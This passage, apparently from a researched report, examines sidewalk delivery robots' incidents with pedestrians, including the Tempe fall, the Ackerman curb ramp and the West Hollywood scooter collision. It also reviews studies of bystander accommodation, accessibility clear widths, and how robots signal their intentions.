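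The robot's own video and logs might settle the disagreement. On the day of the fall, a Starship representative said footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock. KYMA says the company gave the police this video, but the released report records only that the officer was waiting for it. The footage described in the report is from security cameras.

Three causes remain possible. The sensors may have registered a car that was not there, or one outside the cameras' view. The software may have backed the robot away from a real car, as designed, without checking that the space behind it was clear. Or a remote supervisor may have driven the robot backward. A retreat from traffic could plausibly explain the first reversal, but not why the robot reversed toward Perez again after she had fallen. The cause should be considered unknown until someone publishes the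 logs.

Perez expected the robot to keep moving away from her, so she went to pass behind it, which is usually safer than stepping in front of a moving vehicle. The robot had already reversed once in the same three minutes of footage, but the report does not say whether she saw it. Few people would have taken that first reversal as a warning that the robot might do it again.

The lawsuit was in the news by mid-July 2026. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that Perez filed it in Maricopa County Superior Court, alleging negligence and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The defendants are Starship and the unnamed remote operator responsible for watching the robot. According to the complaint, the operator either failed to step in as Perez walked nearby or steered the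 robot into her. Arizona law requires the company to have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take control of it, so either allegation would bear on whether Starship met that requirement. The complaint also alleges that Starship failed to yield to a pedestrian and used the campus to test and refine its driving software.

Perez is seeking damages for medical costs, lost wages, and pain and suffering. Her lawyers say the injuries have left her with a lifelong impairment. At the end of July 2026, the case was still at the complaint stage, and no court had ruled on these claims.

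### Running for a bus in Chicago

A man tripped over a Serve robot in Chicago in autumn 2025 while trying to catch a bus, and he and Serve disagree about how badly he was hurt. Government Technology doesn't report whether the robot was moving, which affects what a city or an operator should learn from the incident.

If the robot was standing still, the calculations about delays and braking don't apply. A stopped robot is a low, solid object in the path of someone looking at a bus, and a person running at 4 m/s covers two meters in the half second it takes to glance down. A pedestrian who saw the runner coming would probably have stepped aside, but a robot that stops for whatever is in front of it stays in his path. The incident would then count as "intended behavior", and the remedy is to keep robots from waiting near bus stops or on the direct line to them. If the robot moved into his path,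 the cause may be its perception or planning.

The robots' height may have contributed in either case. In Seoul's central business district, Cheon and Shin watched people walking fast and looking at their phones encounter knee-high robots. There were abrupt stops and near-collisions, and some people looked back at the robot or filmed it only afterward. In areas with families, cyclists and older people, more passers-by were curious, and some blocked the robots for fun. Testing a robot only on these quieter streets will therefore not reveal the hazard it can pose in a business district.

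### How bystanders make room

Falls are rare and most passes are unremarkable, partly because bystanders do much of the adjusting needed to avoid a collision. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, recorded about 12 hours of video over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, two English towns where Starship delivers. They ordered goods and followed the robots from shop to customer, and also followed robots they happened to meet. Pelikan checked the observations during a week of fieldwork in Tallinn.

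In the videos Pelikan and colleagues studied, most people gave the robots little attention and treated them as an ordinary part of the street. The robots got through because people made small adjustments for them, which the researchers describe as "granting passage." They call the effort involved accommodation work. The scenes that people like to share were a small part of what happened. Someone interrupted a walk to press a crossing button for a robot, someone else grabbed a robot's antenna, and a group of excited children blocked one while they inspected it.

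The method shows how accommodation happens, but it covers only twelve hours of chosen journeys in two towns, so it cannot show what share of passes needed a person to move. Gehrke, Phair, Russo and colleagues came closer to a count in *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*. They set up nine cameras at Northern Arizona University and analyzed 201 encounters by hand. They measured the time between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there, which traffic engineers call post-encroachment time. For example, if a cyclist clears a crossing point one second before a robot traveling at 1.8 m/s reaches it, the robot was 1.8 m away when the cyclist left.

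Gehrke and colleagues found several moderate to severe encounters with delivery robots, and recorded pedestrians and cyclists swerving or stopping to avoid a collision. The problems were slightly worse for cyclists, who also said in a survey that they were less comfortable sharing paths with the robots.

A short time gap between two parties is weaker evidence of danger when both are moving slowly. Walkers often cut behind one another with a second to spare and think nothing of it. The gap also doesn't measure what each side expected. Until the robot reversed, the encounter in Tempe would have looked like an ordinary pass with a short gap.

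Hand counting also limits how many encounters researchers can study. Zug and colleagues instead used the cameras on a robot called Claudi, which they drove by remote control around a 2.2 km route through the center of Freiberg, in eastern Germany. Five usable trips produced 987 encounters with people, or about 90 per kilometer and three a minute. The software counted everyone the cameras tracked, including people who were never in the way, and it may have counted some people twice. Still, this method counts encounters directly, unlike measuring miles or robot-hours.

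*Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of a pilot. The researchers observed robots from the startup Kiwibot in three Pittsburgh neighborhoods between June and December 2021. The robots weighed 34 pounds, had a top speed of 4 mph, and carried a flag 1.2 m high to make them easier to see. The pilot used ten robots, with no more than three operating at once. At first an employee stayed near each robot, but later only a remote operator monitored it.

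Residents placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot simulated 1,400 more by sending empty robots along delivery routes to create more encounters. The researchers watched from the street and interviewed passers-by, city staff and the company. People who knew little about the robots made up stories about what they were for. The robots distracted children and dogs, got in people's way and got stuck, and some passers-by stopped to free them.

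The pilot recorded 17 incidents involving outsiders, of which the paper describes 15:

| Incident | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Someone kicked the robot | 7 |
| Someone flipped it or threw it into a dumpster | 3 |
| Graffiti, a traffic cone placed on it or similar vandalism | 3 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 1 |
| Collision with a seated café customer | 1 |

Thirteen of the 15 incidents were things people did to robots. The only known case of a robot running into a person is the café customer, who was sitting down and could hardly have stepped aside. By the method used earlier for Coco's bus shelter, one such collision in about 1,400 trips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 250 trips to one in 56,000.

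The true rate on an ordinary city street is probably toward the worse end. Many of the routes followed wide or quiet sidewalks, the robots did not operate in heavy rain and snow, and much of one neighborhood was excluded after mapping because its sidewalks were cracked, missing or obstructed. The city also held ten events to introduce residents to the robots, and few commercial operators would do as much.

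A badly behaved robot can look acceptable because people move out of its way. Weinberg and colleagues summarize an experiment in Delft in which researchers deliberately made a robot ignore the people around it. The robot caused conflicts, but people were fairly adaptable and moved aside. An operator that judged it by collisions alone might have been satisfied. To move aside, people must also see the robot, move quickly and find free space, which a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk may not be able to do.

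### Comfort in a hallway

Field studies show how people react on real streets, but researchers cannot control the conditions. To isolate the effect of speed, *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) had 32 volunteers walk toward a robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Each volunteer passed the robot five times, with the robot moving at either 1.4 m/s (3.1 mph) every time or 2.8 m/s (6.3 mph) every time, and rated each pass from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). The volunteers believed the robot was driving itself, but an operator was steering it by remote control.

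Comfort averaged 4.04 for the slower passes and 3.56 for the faster ones. It also rose steeply as the closest distance between robot and person increased to about half a meter, then leveled off. Of the six measures the researchers compared, time to collision was most closely related to comfort. It also makes sense as an explanation, since a faster robot at the same distance would reach a person sooner.

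The effect of speed is less certain than its reported significance implies. The researchers report a significant relationship from 158 usable passes, but these came from only 16 people at each speed. If every pass counts as separate evidence, the difference of 0.48 points is about three times its standard error. If each person gave the same rating five times, the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The true ratio is somewhere between these two figures.

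The ratings also moved closer together over the five passes:

| Pass | Average at 1.4 m/s | Average at 2.8 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4.25 | 3.44 |
| Third | 4.06 | 3.44 |
| Fifth | 3.81 | 3.81 |

Neither trend was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence that people had adapted. That conclusion is fair, but the two groups gave the same average rating by the last pass. People who meet a robot every day might eventually be less bothered by its speed than these averages suggest, but only a longer experiment could test this.

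The hallway ratings may be higher than a robot driving itself would have earned at the same speeds, because an operator was secretly controlling the robot. In another set of trials, *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compared remote-controlled passes with passes by two autonomous versions of the social force software. People rated the remote-controlled passes as more comfortable than either, apparently because the movement was smoother.

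The volunteers were 23 to 41 years old, with an average age of 25.7, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots. The researchers expected people who volunteer for such a study to view robots favorably, and the group's trust in robots was above neutral. The results don't show how an 80-year-old, a child or someone who dislikes the robots would rate the same pass. The participants also knew that a robot was coming and only had to walk.

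The sample is also too small to show much about injuries. Even if none of the 158 passes ended in contact, the rule of three from the previous section excludes only contact rates above about one in 53 passes. A rate that high would be intolerable on a street where a robot meets three people a minute. Every pass was head-on, whereas Perez was hurt while crossing behind a robot that had already gone by. Perez was also 73, more than 30 years older than the oldest volunteer.

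## Leaving room for people with disabilities

A delivery robot that stops in a tight spot can leave someone in a wheelchair or on a mobility scooter with nowhere to go. Most people get past by stepping sideways, turning their shoulders or walking in the road for a few paces. Wheelchair and scooter users can't sidestep or turn to fit through. They usually can't move into the road either, because a typical curb is about six inches high and they need a curb ramp (also called a curb cut), the short slope at a crossing, to get down.

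### How much width a robot takes up

Clear width is the width of a sidewalk or corridor left free for people to pass. The US Department of Justice's 2010 standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) require a clear width of at least 36 inches on an accessible route, or 32 inches at a short narrow point such as a doorway. In 2023 the US Access Board, the federal agency that drafts accessibility guidelines, set a minimum of 48 inches for sidewalks. Those guidelines are binding only where another federal agency adopts them. By early 2025 the Department of Transportation had adopted them for transit stops and the General Services Administration for federal sites.

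Most sidewalk robots are about two feet wide. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives dimensions that work out to a width of about 22 inches for Starship's robot and at least 28 for Roxo, a larger robot that FedEx tested. Failure First, a research program on how robots fail, puts Serve's robot at about 24 inches and a motorized wheelchair at about 36. Together they would fill a standard 60-inch sidewalk, so they could pass only if both kept exactly to its edges, although Failure First concludes that they cannot pass.

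| On a 60-inch sidewalk | Clear width left |
| --- | --- |
| 22-inch robot against one edge | 38 inches |
| 24-inch robot against one edge | 36 inches |
| 28-inch robot against one edge | 32 inches |
| 24-inch robot, 6 inches in from the edge | 30 inches |
| 24-inch robot in the middle | 18 inches on each side |
| 24-inch robot at one edge, 12-inch sign at the other | 24 inches |
| 24-inch robot at one edge, 24-inch bench at the other | 12 inches |

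Only the first two rows meet the 36-inch minimum, and none reaches 48 inches. The bench or the robot alone would leave 36 inches, but together they leave 12. Whether a stopped robot blocks a wheelchair therefore depends on what is opposite it, which can change whenever a café puts out a sign. A sidewalk needs at least 72 inches free of furniture to leave 48 inches beside a 24-inch robot.

Curb ramps leave even less room. The ADA minimum width is 36 inches, so a 24-inch-wide robot waiting on a ramp that narrow leaves 12 inches. On a 48-inch ramp, it leaves 24 inches, still less than most wheelchairs need.

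### The curb ramp on Forbes Avenue

Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh on October 21, 2019, when she saw a Starship robot on the curb ramp ahead of her. Forbes is a busy four-lane street on the University of Pittsburgh campus. Starship was testing about 25 robots on the campus that month, and they had only recently begun to travel without a human handler behind them.

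Ackerman opens her essay, republished by NCDJ (2019), a center on disability and journalism, by recalling that she had expected a frustrating face-off with a delivery robot on a narrow sidewalk sooner or later. She hadn't imagined one with traffic behind her. The robot did not cross with the other pedestrians, and it did not move when she reached the curb. She presumably expected it to do one or the other, as a person would have. The walk signal ended and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She forced her wheelchair up the curb beside the ramp, which caused a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

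US traffic engineers usually allow pedestrians one second for every 3.5 feet of road, or about 13 seconds to cross four 11-foot lanes. If a robot on the ramp needs a remote supervisor to move it, the request, the response and the maneuver must all fit into the time remaining. A robot that waits to cross until it detects that the road is safe may endanger the person in front of it, even if its behavior is cautious with respect to cars.

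The university answered Ackerman's Twitter posts within two hours and paused the tests, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The next day a Starship spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologized. He said the robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp and a mapping error had put this one in the wrong place. Starship had corrected the mapping for that intersection and was reviewing the others.

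The robots returned on Friday of the same week. Martines's *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* quotes a university statement that people would supervise the tests and that Starship had changed its maps to leave more space at crossings. Regular service began in January, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

If Starship's explanation is right, a staff mistake put the robot on the ramp, and correcting the map was a sensible fix. But the mistake doesn't explain why the robot stayed there with a wheelchair user in front of it, and a robot can end up on a ramp for other reasons, such as a dead battery or a crowd behind it.

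The mapping error also doesn't explain two other reports. Heather Tomko, a research coordinator who uses a wheelchair, told The Pitt News that on the same Monday a robot in the middle of a sidewalk had left her no way past. Earlier that month another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a sidewalk, according to The Spoon.

Starship said it had tested its robots with Guide Dogs, Disability Rights UK and the Royal National Institute of Blind People, and a local community group had hosted a public meeting with Starship staff in August. But people at a meeting can't spot an error in the map of one intersection. Ackerman doubted there was a better place for the robot to wait: "I don't see a reasonable explanation for where it's going to go." A robot waiting behind the ramp no longer traps someone in the road, but it may get in the way of people heading for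 the crossing.

### The collision in West Hollywood

Mark Chaney, a therapist who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home through West Hollywood on September 12, 2025, when he tried to pass a Serve robot. He said it moved into his way each time he changed course, according to *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a Los Angeles Times story reprinted in Disability Scoop. The robot then crossed in front of him and stopped, and his scooter hit it as he accelerated to get around it. Like anyone overtaking, Chaney had expected the robot to leave the open side clear when he moved there. He said his scooter had malfunctioned since the collision.

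Serve said that a system "designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield right of way" had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed Chaney close by and came to a full stop, which the company calls its fail-safe state.

A slight lag in the robot's forecast is enough to cause this. Suppose a scooter drifts left to overtake. The robot predicts that it will go straight and moves left to clear the middle. The rider switches to the right, but the forecast still reflects the last second of leftward movement, so the robot moves right. Each time the robot tries to make way, it blocks the gap the rider has just chosen. Two pedestrians sometimes block each other in the same way. Serve has not confirmed that this sequence occurred, but it fits both accounts.

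The robot's full stop then caused harm as well. A rider who is moving at 4 mph, takes one second to react and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 2.6 m to stop, and will hit a robot that cuts in closer than that and halts.

Chaney also told a news agency that the robot backed into him after the impact, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. Serve said it did not reverse, according to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, a machine-written summary of press coverage. The robot's motor logs should show whether it did. Accounts further from the event are less reliable. Failure First, for example, describes the rider as a woman and the robot as motionless.

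Chaney asked Serve to create an accessibility council. According to Soap Central, the company replied that it was "fast-tracking" one and promised to improve its navigation. Serve Robotics' *Our commitments to accessibility* lists seeking feedback from disability advocates but not a standing council.

West Hollywood's Disabilities Advisory Board met twelve days after the collision. According to the city's *Disabilities Advisory Board Minutes* (2025), the vice chair described the incident and the chair repeated his concerns about enforcement. Staff encouraged members to raise the matter during public comment at two other commissions and the City Council, as any resident could.

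The city's rules became stricter after the collision. The first license, in 2020, contained no penalties, but the new contract includes annual fees and fines for ADA violations, according to a city planner in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. The collision may have contributed to the change, but city staff had already briefed the board on terms for a permanent program that March. Toronto's accessibility committee went further in 2021, proposing a ban that the council adopted pending further study.

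People who report problems with robots can face abuse. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision. Some people accused Ackerman of "whining" because no car had hit her. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the program told Next City that complaints are "pretty infrequent". That is evidence that conflicts are not constant, but some people may keep quiet to avoid the treatment that Chaney and Ackerman got.

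### Stopping and yielding

Serve says its robot recognizes wheelchairs and will "yield or pull off the sidewalk rather than requiring anyone to move". In New York Review of Architecture's *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems*, a company representative defended a looser meaning of "yield", in which the robot goes if pedestrians move aside. "Otherwise, we'll sit there forever," he said. Asked about a wheelchair user who needed the full width of the sidewalk, he said the robot would clear out of the way, and trained operators would take over if the sidewalk was too narrow.

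A rule that robots must yield to pedestrians therefore offers less protection than it seems to. Stopping is enough on a wide sidewalk, but a robot that stops on a narrow one can still block the way, so it has to leave. It may have to reverse to the last driveway or wide spot, which takes 20 seconds if the spot is 20 m back and the robot moves at 1 m/s. Reversing is also dangerous, as the fall in Tempe showed, so the robot must check behind itself. A simpler option is a permit that keeps robots off stretches where they could not leave enough room.

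### What people with mobility disabilities asked for

Han and colleagues ran their study in three stages by video call. They first interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, aged 19 to 52, 12 of whom used wheelchairs. Each watched a video of a delivery robot and discussed pictures and clips that varied its size, speed, distance and way of approaching. The researchers then interviewed eight robotics practitioners, four from industry and four from universities. Finally, they held four 90-minute workshops, in each of which one person with a disability and one practitioner designed a robot together.

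Every participant with a disability worried about losing space. When asked what they would do if a robot didn't give way, five said they would back up or leave the sidewalk. Three would go onto grass or uneven ground, though one of them said his wheelchair could sink into wet grass. Others would shelter by a building or change their route. Fourteen of the 15 reacted badly to a picture of a group of robots with gaps between them, partly because they couldn't judge whether a gap was wide enough or would stay open.

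Three participants objected to the standard solution of having the robot stop to let them pass, because it might stop in their path. People on foot adjust their course without noticing, but changing direction in a manual wheelchair takes arm strength and careful steering.

People with disabilities mostly asked for ways to control the robots. Several wanted a button or voice command that would send the robot off the sidewalk, and some wanted a direct way to reach a person at the company. If nobody was available, they wanted the robot to show bystanders how to disable and move it. No single size suited everyone. Large robots took up room and frightened people, while small ones were hard to see from a wheelchair and too low to touch.

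The practitioners agreed that people with disabilities should be involved early, and the four from industry explained why that seldom happens. One said her company ranked tasks by how many people they affected, which pushes accessibility down the list. Another said many startups skip it because "they would run out of money before they could make their first robot". One academic proposed that robots replan automatically when someone approaches a curb cut, which is the behavior Ackerman needed. Two others suggested separate robot lanes. Han and colleagues ask whether these lanes would take more space from people who already have too little.

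The sharper disagreements came in the workshops:

- Michael, the head of a robotics startup, admitted that a robot could not match a human helper who fetches five groceries in 20 minutes. Adrianne, who uses a power wheelchair, didn't mind if it took three times as long, because she disliked inconveniencing people.
- Michael started from an existing robot, and Adrianne objected that its base would block the way. They put the arm on a shopping cart, so that it took up no extra floor.
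- Lily, who walks with canes, wanted a cargo robot that could change height so that she wouldn't lose her balance reaching for it. Bella, a researcher, feared that a shape-changing robot would frighten older people. Lily held firm, and the feature stayed.

The four pairs designed the cargo carrier, the grocery fetcher, a crosswalk guide and a snowplow, but no robot that brings restaurant meals. Twelve of the 15 interviewees said they would be interested in using delivery robots, but they wanted something in return for the space the robots take up.

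The participants responded to images and imagined encounters, and the study included nobody over 52. The industry practitioners worked mostly on other kinds of robots, such as home and cleaning machines. The study is therefore better evidence of what to test on a real sidewalk than of how often each problem occurs. The researchers also warn that companies could use accessibility features mainly to justify putting robots on sidewalks.

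### Meeting a robot without seeing it

A blind pedestrian's first difficulty is knowing that a robot is there. A white cane finds an obstacle about a meter ahead, which gives someone walking at 1.2 m/s about 0.8 seconds to react to a parked robot. If the robot is coming toward them at 1.8 m/s and doesn't slow down, they have a third of a second. People who walk the same route daily learn where the poles and benches are, but a robot may be somewhere new every time. In earlier research that Han and colleagues cite, people with visual impairments called mobile service robots "unfamiliar moving obstacles" with no clear intent.

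A guide dog doesn't always help a blind pedestrian get past a stopped robot. Haben Girma, a deafblind disability-rights lawyer, was walking with her guide dog, Mylo, when a robot stopped in front of them. Girma (2020) writes that she hoped it would recognize a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed put, and Mylo eventually sat down. She couldn't tell whether the robot was waiting for her, waiting for help or broken.

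Serve says it worked with the blind community to develop sounds that help blind people locate and track its robots. Each robot also has a customer service number in raised lettering and braille, but people can read it by touch only if they have found the robot and can safely stand beside it. Sound does little for blind people who are also deaf, and it can make it harder for blind pedestrians to hear the traffic they listen to when judging when to cross. Nine of the people Han and colleagues interviewed wanted robots to announce themselves, but the researchers caution that voice features might not suit people with visual impairments.

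Blind pedestrians therefore need robots that they can locate by sound, that don't drown out the sounds of the street, and that stay out of the paths people walk to reach a crossing. The simplest fix for Forbes Avenue is to move the waiting robot from the ramp to the sidewalk just behind it. This helps a wheelchair user leave the road, but may put the robot directly in a blind pedestrian's path.

### Robots as sidewalk surveyors

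Operators answer some of this criticism by pointing out that their robots need the same things wheelchair users do, such as smooth pavement and working curb ramps. The robots repeatedly travel the same blocks with cameras and distance sensors, so they could record damage. Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, collected about 35,000 data points on sidewalk conditions in a year and rated the severity of each problem. Its co-founder told Next City that Washington, D.C. requires this information. Coco reports obstructions to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, in four US cities. Next City describes the service as covering hazards such as badly parked scooters and cars. Adding the robots' own positions would improve it.

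Measuring sidewalk width with a robot is technically plausible. In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses*, Tong, Simoni and colleagues (2025) took a small robot on 101 trips around a university campus in Stockholm. Software identified the sidewalk in each camera image, matched it to three-dimensional points from the same stereo camera and calculated its width. The robot also recorded how uneven the surface was. A person drove it manually for safety, so the trial tested the sensing but not a working delivery service.

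Next City found little sign that cities use this data to improve accessibility. The one exception it found was three curb ramps in Venice, Los Angeles. Coco had worked out which new ramps would reconnect the most blocks for wheelchairs and robots, but it had to take its request to the local council office, as any resident might.

Money from robot companies may be more useful than maps. West Hollywood collects $4 per robot per day from Serve and Coco as a share of advertising revenue and puts the money, along with fees and fines, into a fund for accessibility improvements. A city report estimated $40,000 to $80,000 a year, which would pay for some ramps but not for rebuilding a city's sidewalks. Raising that much from advertising alone would take 27 to 55 robots operating every day, at $1,460 per robot per year.

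The maps also have gaps. West Hollywood's 2021 rules barred robots from substandard sidewalks, WEHOonline (2024) reports, and Kiwibot's Pittsburgh pilot skipped much of one neighborhood for a similar reason. Robot.com's co-founder likewise says robots shouldn't use a sidewalk too narrow for one to pass a wheelchair, though he declined to give a minimum width. These are good safety rules, but they mean that robots making deliveries will collect the least data where the sidewalks are worst, so a city that wants to know about those streets will have to send someone to inspect them.

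## Showing people what the robot will do next

A stranger who meets a delivery robot needs to know where it will go next and whether it has noticed them, and people are bad at guessing. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people online clips of a four-legged robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or setting off, and asked what it would do next.

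| Signal in the clip | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14% |
| Leaning, crouching or gesturing | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Guessing at random among the five named answers would have been right 20% of the time. But people who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, so many were wrong without suspecting it. People were no less confident after contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body leaned left, than after no signal at all. A robot with a faulty display could therefore mislead people without making them wary.

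The percentages would probably be lower on a street, because the researchers enlarged the display in the clips and viewers had nothing else to watch. A wheeled robot can't crouch, but it can signal in other ways. *To Smile or Not to Smile?*, by Schneider, Billah and Fitter, describes Starship's robot as having headlights, rear blinkers, speakers and a flag that lights up.

| Signal | Reason to use it | How it can fail |
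| --- | --- | --- |
| Lights | Cheap, and visible in the dark | Sun glare; people must know the code |
| Arrow or text on a screen | Gives the direction or action outright | Hard to read from afar or from the side; young children can't read text |
| Path projected on the ground | Marks the strip the robot will use | Daylight washes it out; feet and bags block it |
| Flag | Makes a low robot visible in a crowd | Marks its position, not its direction |
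| Beep or horn | Reaches people who are looking elsewhere | Traffic noise; deaf people; several robots that sound alike |
| Speech | Can carry a precise message | Noise, language and the time it takes |
| Head or eyes | People already read each other's gaze | Implies that the robot sees what its eyes point at |
| Early movement | Needs no display or shared language | Needs open space and a clear view; no help to a blind person |

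### Lights, arrows and words

In *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots*, Kannan, Lee and Min (2021) surveyed 152 people, most of them connected with a university where robots already delivered food. Of the 125 who had encountered a delivery robot, 98 agreed that the robots' movements were ambiguous. Participants rated the clarity of animated signals on a scale of 1 to 7, and rated screens slightly higher than lights, at 4.9 to 4.6.

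People liked a plain arrow best as a signal that the robot would turn. When the word "STOP" was used to signal that the robot would stop, some took it as an order to the pedestrian, which could cause a stand-off. Participants preferred a version that included the word "ROBOT", and some suggested "-ing" forms instead.

They also rated a pair of flashing lights 5.7 for signaling a turn, but the researchers had explained the maneuver before showing the lights. A passer-by would have to work out the maneuver from the lights.

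Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, tested that harder task in a mock hallway 1.85 m wide at the University of Texas at Austin. A volunteer and a robot approached each other down the middle. When they were 4 m apart, the robot signaled that it would move to its left, and at 2.75 m it moved. Anyone who hadn't started to move aside by then would almost certainly come within a meter of it, which counted as a conflict. Pedestrians in North America usually pass on the right, so people who followed this habit would step into the robot's path.

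All 11 volunteers who saw blinking turn signals came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw an animated head on a screen turn toward the lane the robot was about to take. If the two signals worked equally well, the chance that all eight people who avoided conflict were in the head group would be about 0.6%, so the difference is probably real despite the small numbers. The head might have done better with more warning. It took 1.5 seconds to turn, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers the 1.25 m between signal and maneuver in 0.9 seconds, and the robot's own speed shortens that time further.

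People can learn what a robot's turn signal means. Participants in an earlier hallway test could not understand one, according to *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018). But Hart and colleagues explain that seeing the robot signal and turn once was enough for people to understand it. People who live on a fleet's routes see this every day, though visitors do not.

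People also understand robot signals less well in person than on video. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared lights with a small humanoid figure that rode on a mobile robot and spoke, pointed and turned its head. They showed the same messages to 97 people by online video and to 139 visitors in person at a Munich science museum. Across both groups, 33% recognized a sweeping yellow light as a turn announcement, while 77% recognized the figure's turn announcement. On average, people answered 65% correctly online and 35% correctly in the museum, with the largest drop for lights, even though the museum visitors stood in a screened-off area and were watching the robot on purpose.

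People understood red error lights much better, with 77% of answers correct, presumably because they already associate red with faults. A stopped robot could use a red light to show that it has broken down and isn't waiting for someone to pass.

Schreiter and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the person recognized that a turn was coming, regardless of direction. Direction is harder to convey in words, because a robot facing you that announces "Turning left" will move to your right. An arrow avoids this problem if it points the way the robot will move. Projecting the arrow on the floor should be clearer still, and Hart and colleagues cite an experiment in which this worked in a hallway. Kannan and colleagues doubt that it would work outdoors, where the light changes and objects get in the way.

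### Moving aside early

A robot can also show people where it will go by changing course while it is still far away. Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Look Further* with 42 Toyota employees, who walked toward an indoor delivery robot in a mock apartment hallway. In one version, the robot moved from the middle to the left, the customary side in Japan, when the person was 8 m away. In the others, it was already on the left, and when the person came within 1.2 m, it drove on, slowed down or stopped.

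People rated the early move safer and smoother than all three alternatives, and more polite than slowing or driving on. The move showed them where the robot was going and that it had detected them. One participant "felt a sense of security" when the robot seemed to recognize them. The early move did not get people down the hallway any faster.

Timing probably explains much of the result. The robot drove at 0.4 m/s, so a person walking at 1.4 m/s had about 4.4 seconds to see what it was doing, compared with 0.7 seconds when it reacted at 1.2 m. A sidewalk robot moving at 1.8 m/s would have to react about 14 m away to give the same warning, and on a busy street other people would be between it and the person approaching. Reacting earlier is also not always better, since in a pilot with ten people, a move at 6 m felt uncomfortably close but one at 10 m confused some of them.

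The robot drove 20 cm closer to the wall in the early-move version, so some of that version's higher ratings may reflect the extra room rather than the early move. At blind corners, where the robot couldn't detect people from far away, no version did significantly better than the others. A few participants didn't want any special behavior and preferred to step around the robot themselves.

### Flags, beeps and voices

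Early movement doesn't help someone who isn't looking. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tried to get the attention of passers-by on a university campus in Sydney with a white box on wheels marked "on delivery". Hidden researchers drove it up to a puddle and made it look stuck. The trials lasted 15.5 hours, and by the researchers' traffic counts about 13,000 people went past.

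Adding a flag that waved and nodded made little difference. A two-note beep made more people glance up, including some who had been looking at their phones, but few understood it as a request for help. Among 21 people who noticed the robot and walked on, two took the flag for a greeting and three thought the beep was warning them not to bump into the robot. People about to walk into a robot do need such a warning.

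Without an added sound, a wheeled robot may be hard to hear. The wheeled robot in *Sound Matters* (2024) makes a continuous high-pitched sound, while a four-legged one makes rhythmic thuds of the same measured intensity. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) describes a laboratory test in which 18 people listening for such robots in background noise detected the four-legged one from farther away.

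All the participants with visual impairments in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) wanted approaching robots to make a distinctive sound. But a listener may misjudge the position of a robot driving around them, and several robots making the same sound would be even harder to locate.

Speech can convey more than a beep but needs quieter surroundings. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) reports a test of spoken and visual vehicle signals with hearing, deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Seven participants found the voice too quiet, and five of them couldn't hear it when the vehicle was some distance away. One warned that people with high-frequency hearing loss would struggle with a high-pitched female voice. A robot and a walker approaching each other at a combined 3.2 m/s cover 10 m in about three seconds, so a sentence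 that people can hear only at close range may end too late to help.

### Walking alongside the robots in Seoul

Commercial robots in Seoul already talk to pedestrians. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), Cheon and Shin followed the robots on foot for a week in each of two districts, a crowded commercial center and a quieter area of offices and new housing. They chose places where robots had been running for more than a year, so the novelty would have worn off.

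The method comes from sociologists who walk with people through a city to learn how they use it. Cheon and Shin first mapped the participating shops and pick-up points. They also ordered food and followed the robot from its docking station to the hand-over. After that they waited near the station, often at a café, and walked with each robot that set out, matching its pace and noting its route, the times and the people it met. Later they watched from across the street to see when people noticed a robot and stepped aside.

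The researchers moved with the robot, so they could interview people they had just seen react to it. A woman handing out leaflets waved a robot on, telling it to "Move along quickly", and they interviewed her about it during a long red light. A delivery rider on a bench at first took the researchers for missionaries and told them not to bother him, so the interviews may underrepresent people who are busy or wary of strangers.

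People almost always gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside first. To get people to make room, the robots sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice that said, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." Some people hesitated in front of a robot, sidestepped at the last moment or brushed against its side. At lunchtime, the robots frequently stopped and honked in the crowd. Office workers on their way to eat complained that the robots were in the way, but some patted them on the way back.

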